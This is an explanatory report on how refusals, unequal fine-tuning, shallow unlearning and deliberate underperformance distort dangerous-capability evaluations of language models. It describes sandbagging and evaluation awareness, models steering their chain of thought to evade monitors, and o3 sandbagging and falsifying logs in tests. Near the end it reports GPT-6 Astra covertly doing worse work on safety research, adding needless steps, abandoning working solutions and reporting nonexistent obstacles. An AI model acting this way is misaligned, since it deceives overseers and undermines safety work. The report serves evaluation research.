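| Model | Refusal rate | Score if refusals are failures | Score if refusals are left out | Score if refusals are successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
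| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 80% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 0% | none | 100% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

The gap between the limits equals the refusal rate, which is 13 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85 for Opus. For the three models that refused everything, the gap covers the whole scale, so their scores of zero give no information about their ability. All three were proficient on the plain test servers.

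Jones and colleagues attribute Nemotron's 2% score to malformed tool calls and runs that ended too early, so refusals do not explain it. They also doubt that the model lacked security knowledge. Every model ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and a different scaffold might have raised Nemotron's score.

### How refusals vary with the setup

Jones and colleagues also routed the organisations' actual websites through their own server and placed the same flaws in detailed pages within them. Six of the eight models then refused at most 5% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate fell from 100% to zero, and Opus 4.5's fell from 85% to zero. GPT-5.2 still refused 62% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%. Success rates fell only slightly.

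In the first setup, Opus looked less than a fifth as useful as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the second, refusals would have left hardly any gap between them. Both the websites and the instructions changed between setups, so the study cannot show whether greater realism lowered refusals. Either way, an evaluator cannot measure a model's refusal rate on one test and use it to correct the model's score on another.

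The refusal rate can also change while the evaluator's setup stays the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now regularly runs a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' results were flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A knowledge test taken before and after that change could have shown a large gain in biology knowledge where there was none.

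Whether a model refuses can also depend on who is asking. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An outside tester who sends hundreds of attack-like requests may look like such a user, and would then record a lower score than the developer does.

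Some refusals come from separate filters that developers run to block requests, rather than from the model itself. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A cybersecurity test of Fable 5 therefore largely measures the safeguards. It may also measure another model, since Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a set of third-party notes, describes flagged queries being passed to an older Claude Opus.

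### Which cybersecurity requests models refuse most

The best breakdown of refusals by type of request comes from a study of people with a legitimate purpose. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of these requests, but the rate depended heavily on the task.

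| Type of request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Two suites labelled "cybersecurity" can therefore produce very different refusal rates in the same model. Rates also differed between models, at 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. All three models date from 2024, so the pattern is more likely to hold today than the exact rates.

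Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues sorted real requests by keyword rather than writing matched pairs, so the difference may partly reflect the type of task, although they describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. A classifier given only the keywords and any claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. Models therefore seem to refuse requests that, taken as a whole, resemble an attack. They also refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often than those that did not (21.8% against 11.6%), so an evaluator who truthfully describes a test as authorised cannot assume that this will reduce refusals.

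Newer safeguards block different requests. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's filters allow analysis of source code but block searches for flaws in compiled programs, and that they intervene 85% less often than Claude Fable 5's.

Tasks in a dangerous-capability suite are designed to resemble attacks, so refusals distort its scores far more than those of most other benchmarks. By contrast, on *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a benchmark of 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused ten conversations, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. Excluding those conversations moved neither model's score beyond its margin of error.

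### Weak answers with no stated objection

A model can also decline a task without saying so. Campbell and colleagues distinguish between flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and "degraded assistance", meaning generic guidance that avoids usable detail. They found all three by searching for typical phrases, so a weak answer that contains none of them counts as a sincere attempt.

Finer grading does not solve the problem. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a language model to classify responses to harmless requests as helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. If this scheme were applied to hazardous questions, "unhelpful compliance" would include answers both from models that do not know more and from models that know more but leave it out.

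Some developers now train models to give answers of this kind. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a move from outright refusals to "safe completions". On subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm, the model may answer in general terms and omit the hazardous detail. This is sensible when the model is serving the public, but on a test that awards marks for detail, it looks the same as not knowing the answer.

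*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The study ran 15 models through nine published tests, including one in which the model writes paragraphs meant to convince another language model of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for the models tested. If none of the corrections convinced the other model of the claim, its success rate over all paragraphs would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%.

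Individual models declined, openly or indirectly, to write 12% to 84% of the paragraphs as asked, and those that declined more tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.81). The more capable models declined more often, so scores on this test tended to fall as general capability rose (−0.57), and the models most able to mislead people tended to look the least dangerous. However, models may have agreed to argue mainly for the easier claims, which would inflate GPT-5.6 Sol's 91%.

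Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that gave reliable results. On one of these, it refused every attempt. Its low manipulation scores are almost no evidence of how well it could manipulate someone if it complied.

Dementaviciute and colleagues could count the indirect refusals because a paragraph either supports a false claim or does not. A vague answer to a question about a laboratory procedure does not show whether the model refused. It gets the same score whether it comes from ignorance, training in safe completions or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's monitors failed to detect deliberate underperformance in GPT-6 Astra when testers prompted the model to evade the monitors.

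### Testing a helpful-only model

The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained with little or no refusal of harmful requests. Anthropic's recent system cards report results from such versions on a simulated covert influence campaign. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused the task, and that refusal could not show whether the model was able to do it. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run such an operation on its own, which is much better evidence of a limit than the refusal.

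The same method produced a more worrying result for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, although the test uses simulated targets and appears to have become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 scored above that of Opus 5 and slightly below that of Mythos 5.1. All three versions had reduced refusal training, so differences in willingness are less likely to explain their ranking.

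OpenAI has also corrected for refusals statistically, by counting them as successes in its biological and chemical evaluations of GPT-6 Astra to obtain a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. This reverses the usual bias, so the model that refuses most looks the most dangerous. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and its reported scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes most of that rise to safety training rather than greater ability.

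Developers can make a helpful-only version of their own models, but outside testers often have access only to the released version. Special access that lifts the filters is not equivalent to a helpful-only version, because it does not undo the model's own training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious requests in coding and computer use about as often as other recent Claude models.

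Training a model not to refuse, or leaving out the training that makes it refuse, may also change its other abilities, so refusals may not account for the whole difference between a helpful-only model's score and the released model's. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions alongside several safety-trained ones and the final release candidate, which gives some check on this. The helpful-only score helps show what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, while the released model's score is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

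Silent refusals are harder to rule out. thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a check in which a language model searched 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals or sandbagging. A check like this can find an objection in the transcript, but not knowledge that the model never wrote down. A low rate of open refusals also doesn't prove that a helpful-only version is trying its best. GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary release, would have passed that check on the false-claim test even though it declined to argue for most of the claims.

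## What fine-tuning reveals that prompting does not

A helpful-only model can score below its ability even when it tries its best. It may have had little practice with the kind of question in the test, or its developer may have trained it to suppress the relevant knowledge. In either case, a short period of fine-tuning may bring out the ability when prompting does not. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release.

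*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares prompting a helpful-only model with fine-tuning a model on a particular dangerous task. Prompting is convenient because the developer can use one model to test many capabilities, while fine-tuning has to be repeated for each capability. The extra work matters when comparing models, because fine-tuning raises some models' scores far more than others'.

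### Giving every model the same preparation

If two models know the same amount of medicine but only one has practised on thousands of exam questions, that one will probably score higher on a medical exam. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* argues that such differences in practice may explain why some families of models seem better than others. Developers increasingly include task-relevant data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and some include more than others. The paper proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them, a method now known as train-before-test. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, uses this method to avoid ranking a weaker model that prepared for the test above a stronger one that did not.

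Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the method on 61 open models from six families, using 24 benchmarks that covered language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the training questions, kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and scored it on the test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

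Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the fine-tuning. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks on average put about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the fine-tuning and about 12% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

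| | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open (general knowledge) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation in scores that one factor explains, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation in scores that one factor explains, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

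The last two rows come from a principal component analysis, which finds the single number per model that best accounts for its scores on all the benchmarks. After fine-tuning, one number accounted for most of the variation in scores, and it rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other factors in direct evaluation partly reflect how much each model had been trained for particular tasks. Unequal training of this kind makes p(i,s) vary between models, and equal fine-tuning reduces that variation.

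Consistent rankings do not show that the scores are close to the models' limits. If fine-tuning brought out only 70% of every model's ability, the rankings would still be consistent across benchmarks, but every score would be too low. This would not affect a choice of the best model, but it could lead an evaluator to miss that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and none tests a dangerous capability. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

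### Preparing a model without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and fine-tuning on a substitute set can distort the comparison. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the set.

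Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question, with a reward for answering correctly, and so learns the task's format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the training rewards the most common answer. To check that models were not just adapting to those particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained several of them on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

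Two mathematics benchmarks ranked models much more similarly after this training, with the rank correlation rising from 0.58 to 0.91. Scores also rose substantially on a clinical benchmark, in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Gemma-3-1B went from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models scored about as well as human doctors. The training data contained at most one labelled case, so the models can hardly have learned the medicine from it.

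Both stages were necessary here. Without the initial labelled question, a small Qwen model learned to give the same diagnosis almost every time, because unanimous answers earn the full reward even when they are wrong. It diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%.

The method also changed how models compared with their specialised descendants. On MATH500, a small Llama model reportedly scored 0.6%, against 50.0% for a version given extra reasoning training. After both had the same preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so most of the apparent difference in ability disappeared. Different setups may explain part of the change, since the scores before preparation came from other researchers' papers. However, versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead over the original even after preparation.

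Preparing and testing one small model cost 6.6 times as much as testing it directly, compared with about 32 times for fine-tuning on a conventional training set. But the majority vote is unsuitable for writing code, because many different programs can be correct, so agreement between attempts is little evidence of correctness. Wang and Heckel have also not yet tried the method on tasks with many steps. The method is therefore not ready for capture-the-flag exercises, though it could suit multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge.

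### Revealing an ability or teaching it

One objection is that fine-tuning may teach a model something new. In the equation expected score = A(i) × p(i,s), revealing an ability raises p and teaching one raises A, so the score goes up in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's performance as released from its potential, which is what it can achieve after adaptation, and they recommend measuring both. In the first version of the paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) wrote that they fine-tuned the models to compare them on equal terms rather than to improve them. On this view, it matters little if the models learn something from fine-tuning, as long as they all receive the same training.

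They also give evidence that the new rankings reflect something the models already had. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each model predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other sources. Among models that had only been pretrained, ranking the models by this measure agreed well with the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For models also trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.51. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone produced the rankings, but it does not show that the models already had the particular skills, because a model that predicts text well may also learn new skills faster.

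The distinction between latent and newly taught abilities matters more for some threats than others. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the risk includes any ability an attacker could teach it with little effort. If users can only send prompts to a model, an ability that requires extra training poses no immediate threat. A latent ability still might, because someone could find a prompt that brings it out.

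One way to tell the two apart is to measure how much a model has to learn before its score rises. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of q, that answer costs −log₂ q bits. A blind guess among four options costs 2 bits, and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. The excess description length is

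EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average cost on new questions.

Suppose two models both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.2 bits. One stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops straight to 0.2, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.9 bits, so its EDL is 900 bits. The two have identical scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it.

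A single example can be enough because a model may know how to do a task without knowing which task is wanted. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", which a model could answer with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example rules out most of the alternatives.

Experiments fit this account. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits what a model can learn by letting training change only a few of its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a model's original performance and its performance after full fine-tuning, and changing thousands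 to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Changing so few parameters can add only a little information, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

An evaluator could use a tight limit of this kind as a precaution against teaching the model. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a version of train-before-test that leaves the model unchanged. It trains ten vectors, which are strings of numbers placed before each question like a prompt without words. The training runs for 80 steps and takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. A limit tight enough to prevent teaching may also leave some of the model's ability hidden.

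### Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Unlearning would protect better than refusals if it worked, because no prompt can extract knowledge that is no longer in the model. A low score on a knowledge test after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model has stopped producing it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test that largely avoids the problem of fine-tuning teaching the model the answers. It uses facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years in which unrelated twentieth-century events took place. After applying unlearning to all the facts, the tester fine-tunes the model on four fifths of them and asks about the rest. A score well above guessing must therefore come from knowledge that is still in the model.

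Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pretraining, fine-tuning brought the unlearned models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 70% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be about 62%. The unlearned model would still have roughly four fifths of the original's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have been there.

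A check on this reasoning used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% on some of them after fine-tuning on others. In a separate experiment, a model learned the birth years and was then trained to hide some of them, which lowered its accuracy on those to 35%. Fine-tuning raised it to 83%. Since fine-tuning did almost nothing for a model without the knowledge, the recovery is hard to explain as new learning.

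The test works better for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger note that it would be hard to divide an ability such as coding into two parts that have nothing in common. The same is true of most of what a cybersecurity evaluation measures. Failing to recover the facts would not prove that they are gone, because a model could hide each fact in a different way. For birth years that the model had learned by fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods, perhaps because recently added knowledge is more superficial and easier to reverse. Developers who test unlearning only on facts they have just added may therefore overestimate how well it works.

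### How unlearning methods compare under elicitation

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared more methods on hazardous knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to another Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and kept eight versions from different points in each training run. Adding one version published by other researchers gave them 65 versions. They tried 11 elicitation methods on each, five of which changed only the text the model received and six of which altered the model itself.

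The measure was accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing gives about 0.25. The table shows the best version from each of six of the unlearning methods, judged by how much biology knowledge it lost and how much general ability it kept. The last column is a score for long written answers, which depends on both knowledge and fluency.

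| Unlearning method | Before elicitation | Best input-based method | Best method that alters the model | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting (RR) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| PullBack & proJect (PB&J) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
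| Gradient Difference (GradDiff) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Before elicitation, the ELM model looked the safest, with a score no better than guessing. After Che and colleagues altered the models, ELM scored the highest of the unlearned models and matched the original model. Only the TAR model's score stayed low, but its written answers were so poor that it was no longer of much use.

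Guessing has to come off the scores before they can put a limit on detection probability:

p(i,s) ≤ (score with method s − 0.25) / (best score with any method − 0.25).

For the best input-based method, the limit is 0.28 for ELM (0.13/0.46), 0.07 for RR (0.03/0.41), and 1 for the original model, whose best score came from an input-based method. An evaluator who could only change the prompts would therefore have found all the knowledge that anyone brought out of the original model, but at most about a fourteenth of the knowledge in the RR version. The models differ only in the last stage of their training.

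New knowledge gained from fine-tuning cannot explain much of this increase. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, which could in principle have added knowledge, but altering the original model raised its score by only one point, compared with 47 points for the ELM model. A single step of fine-tuning was also enough to raise accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

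### Resistance to elicitation as a measurable trait

Che and colleagues also tested whether a model that resists one elicitation method tends to resist others. They ran a principal component analysis on how much each of the 11 methods had improved each of the 65 models, giving more weight to the models with better unlearning. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation. A model's response to a few methods therefore predicts much of its response to the rest, so resistance to elicitation appears to be a measurable trait, at least within this group of models.

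Resistance to elicitation is not a single trait, though. The first component seems to separate the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text from the other nine methods. The RR model, for example, resisted prompts almost completely but not fine-tuning. Most of the 65 models are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so they amount to fewer than 65 independent observations. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller study of refusals, where three components explained 96% of the variation, but a few components will usually explain most of the variation among only nine models.

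If a model's response to fine-tuning is related to its response to prompting, fine-tuning may help evaluators estimate what a future prompt could bring out, even from a model that users cannot alter. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text did at least as well as the best input-based method. AISI then supplied private input-based methods that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate, but not a guaranteed upper limit. For the original model, which had nothing suppressed, the best prompt scored four points higher than any method that altered the model.

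All these results come from one modestly sized base model, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than carrying out a laboratory project, so a score of 0.71 shows that the knowledge survived but doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Developers have since tried to make unlearning more durable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning by an attacker. That is a clear improvement on a single step, but many people could still do that much fine-tuning.

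### Worst-case fine-tuning of open-weight models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious users can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful purposes or undo its safety training. Because of this risk, the Singapore Consensus treats tests with malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst case.

OpenAI ran such tests on its larger gpt-oss model before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. The researchers made one version of the model that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

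The results differed sharply between biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20% on the long biology questions where the released model had scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. It remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that task. In cybersecurity, performance on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

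Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser better. Neither could help much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks and the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of cases. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, and the model had already been trained extensively in such general skills. The released model's score was therefore a much better guide to its worst case in cybersecurity than in biology.

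The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the company's own tests, and about level with it on biology tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method for OpenAI, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get stronger performance from the model.

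The study also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune them. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all, and says it therefore underestimated the others' worst-case capabilities. This made gpt-oss look more advanced relative to its rivals than it was. The error is on the cautious side for OpenAI's purpose, which was to judge whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger. But the comparison can't fairly show which of the four models is the most dangerous, a problem that train-before-test is meant to correct.

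The study does contain one comparison closer to that standard. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets used to pretrain gpt-oss, but had not done so for its o4-mini model. After Wallace and colleagues used the same data to train both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the datasets seems to have had little effect, although a more thorough filter might have had a larger one.

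Giving models the same fine-tuning before comparing them matters more when they refuse at very different rates. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported on tests by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks. Training it not to refuse would therefore add little to its score, whereas the same step accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. Comparing the released versions would exaggerate GLM-5.2's lead over gpt-oss, or show a lead where none exists.

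## Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and the wrong answers can look like honest mistakes. Unsuitable settings, refusals and gaps in training can also lower a model's score, but without the model aiming to do badly. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025), an early study of the problem, concluded that capability evaluations are vulnerable to sandbagging and that this undermines decisions about developing and releasing AI systems.

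### What a model needs in order to sandbag

To sandbag on its own initiative, a model has to recognise the test, have a reason to do badly and control its performance. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tasks as tests, chooses to underperform on a share b of those, and then hides a share h of its ability. If these shares don't depend on how hard the tasks are, sandbagging multiplies the model's expected score by

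1 − a × b × h.

Evidence that a model recognises tests is not evidence that its scores are too low, because the effect on its scores also depends on how often it deliberately underperforms on the tests it recognises. A model that recognises 90% of tests but underperforms on only 1% of those loses less than 1% of its score, while a model that recognises 20% of tests and deliberately fails half of those loses 10%.

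OpenAI found that, over one stage of training, its o3 model reasoned more and more about being evaluated when it had a reason to do badly on a question-answering test, but not when it had a reason to do well. In one version of the test, the model learned that a high score would have a consequence it might not want, such as losing some of its abilities and not being deployed. In the other, a low score would block deployment. Both versions told the model that it was in an evaluation.

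A model can also underperform without planning to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a malicious developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability evaluations. Underperformance could also arise by accident, through shallow unlearning or through training that stops a model from openly refusing but leaves it quietly underperforming.

Taylor and colleagues cite research in which models adjusted their performance to resemble less capable systems. Models differ in how well they control their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, which developers monitor for signs of misbehaviour. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports on a test in which OpenAI told models to alter this reasoning in specified ways. When the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra complied in most cases, GPT-5.6 Sol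 in about one in six, and GPT-5.5 almost never.

A model with that much control might keep a decision to underperform out of its written reasoning. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". But OpenAI also notes that its evidence of the model evading monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade them. Those tests measure Astra's ability to evade monitors and provide little evidence about whether it would choose to.

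### How often models recognise tests, and what they do then

Most measurements of evaluation awareness count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. During a stage of o3's training that focused on capabilities, OpenAI saw this rise from 2% to 20.6% of runs on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On capability tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test stayed at zero, but broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task became more common on both kinds of test.

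This broader reasoning, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", was not consistently related to misbehaviour. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its earlier answers, metagaming rose during the capabilities training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. The table gives results from two other tests, for the model at the end of that training and for the released model. In the sandbagging test, misbehaviour means deliberately underperforming.

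| Test of o3 | Metagaming, before and after later training | Misbehaviour, before and after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Of the three tests, only the sandbagging test bears directly on capability scores. If o3 failed every question on which it sandbagged, a 10.8% rate would lower its score by about a tenth. That rate comes from a test that gives the model an explicit reason to do badly, unlike an ordinary capability test. The fall in metagaming on the log test may also be misleading, because OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

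Newer models appear to recognise tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi describes as already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6 also shows models getting better at recognising test scenarios and adjusting their behaviour.

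These results cannot be used to rank current models, because developers use different tests and definitions, and counting written remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. A model that writes "this may be a test" more often than another could be better at recognising tests, or only more likely to mention them.

A model's belief about the purpose of a test can matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. They chose the requests that most often led the model to mention testing, then sorted the runs by what it had written.

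| What the model wrote about testing | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its limits | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| The user is testing it, for no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some requests may be more likely both to suggest a test of limits and to be refused. When Zhuang and Aranguri compared runs of the same request, the model complied 32 points more often if it had written about a test of its abilities than if it had written about a test of its limits. The gap ranged from 24 to 46 points when they also altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less aware of testing.

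The researchers tried to establish cause and effect by inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. But the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect, so only the association is usable. That association concerns willingness, since the experiment did not measure the model's ability. Even so, two models could recognise the same dangerous-capability test equally often and still refuse at very different rates if one took it as a test of skill and the other as a test of restraint.

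### GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research

The clearest case of a released model covertly underperforming occurred at OpenAI, where some researchers noticed in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on AI safety projects. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi, the model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project, on evaluating sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

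OpenAI then measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting the work as either AI safety research or AI capabilities research. OpenAI scored the results against a rubric the model could not see.

Astra completed about 10% of the rubric items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Since the tasks in each pair were equally hard, Astra should have been able to score at least as high on the safety versions as it did on the capabilities versions. By the ratio used earlier for scaffolds, it showed at most 10/16, or about 63%, of its ability under the safety framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, scored essentially the same under both framings.

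Open refusals explain only a small part of this. IT之家 gives the gap after OpenAI excluded successive groups of runs:

| Runs included | Gap between framings |
|---|---|
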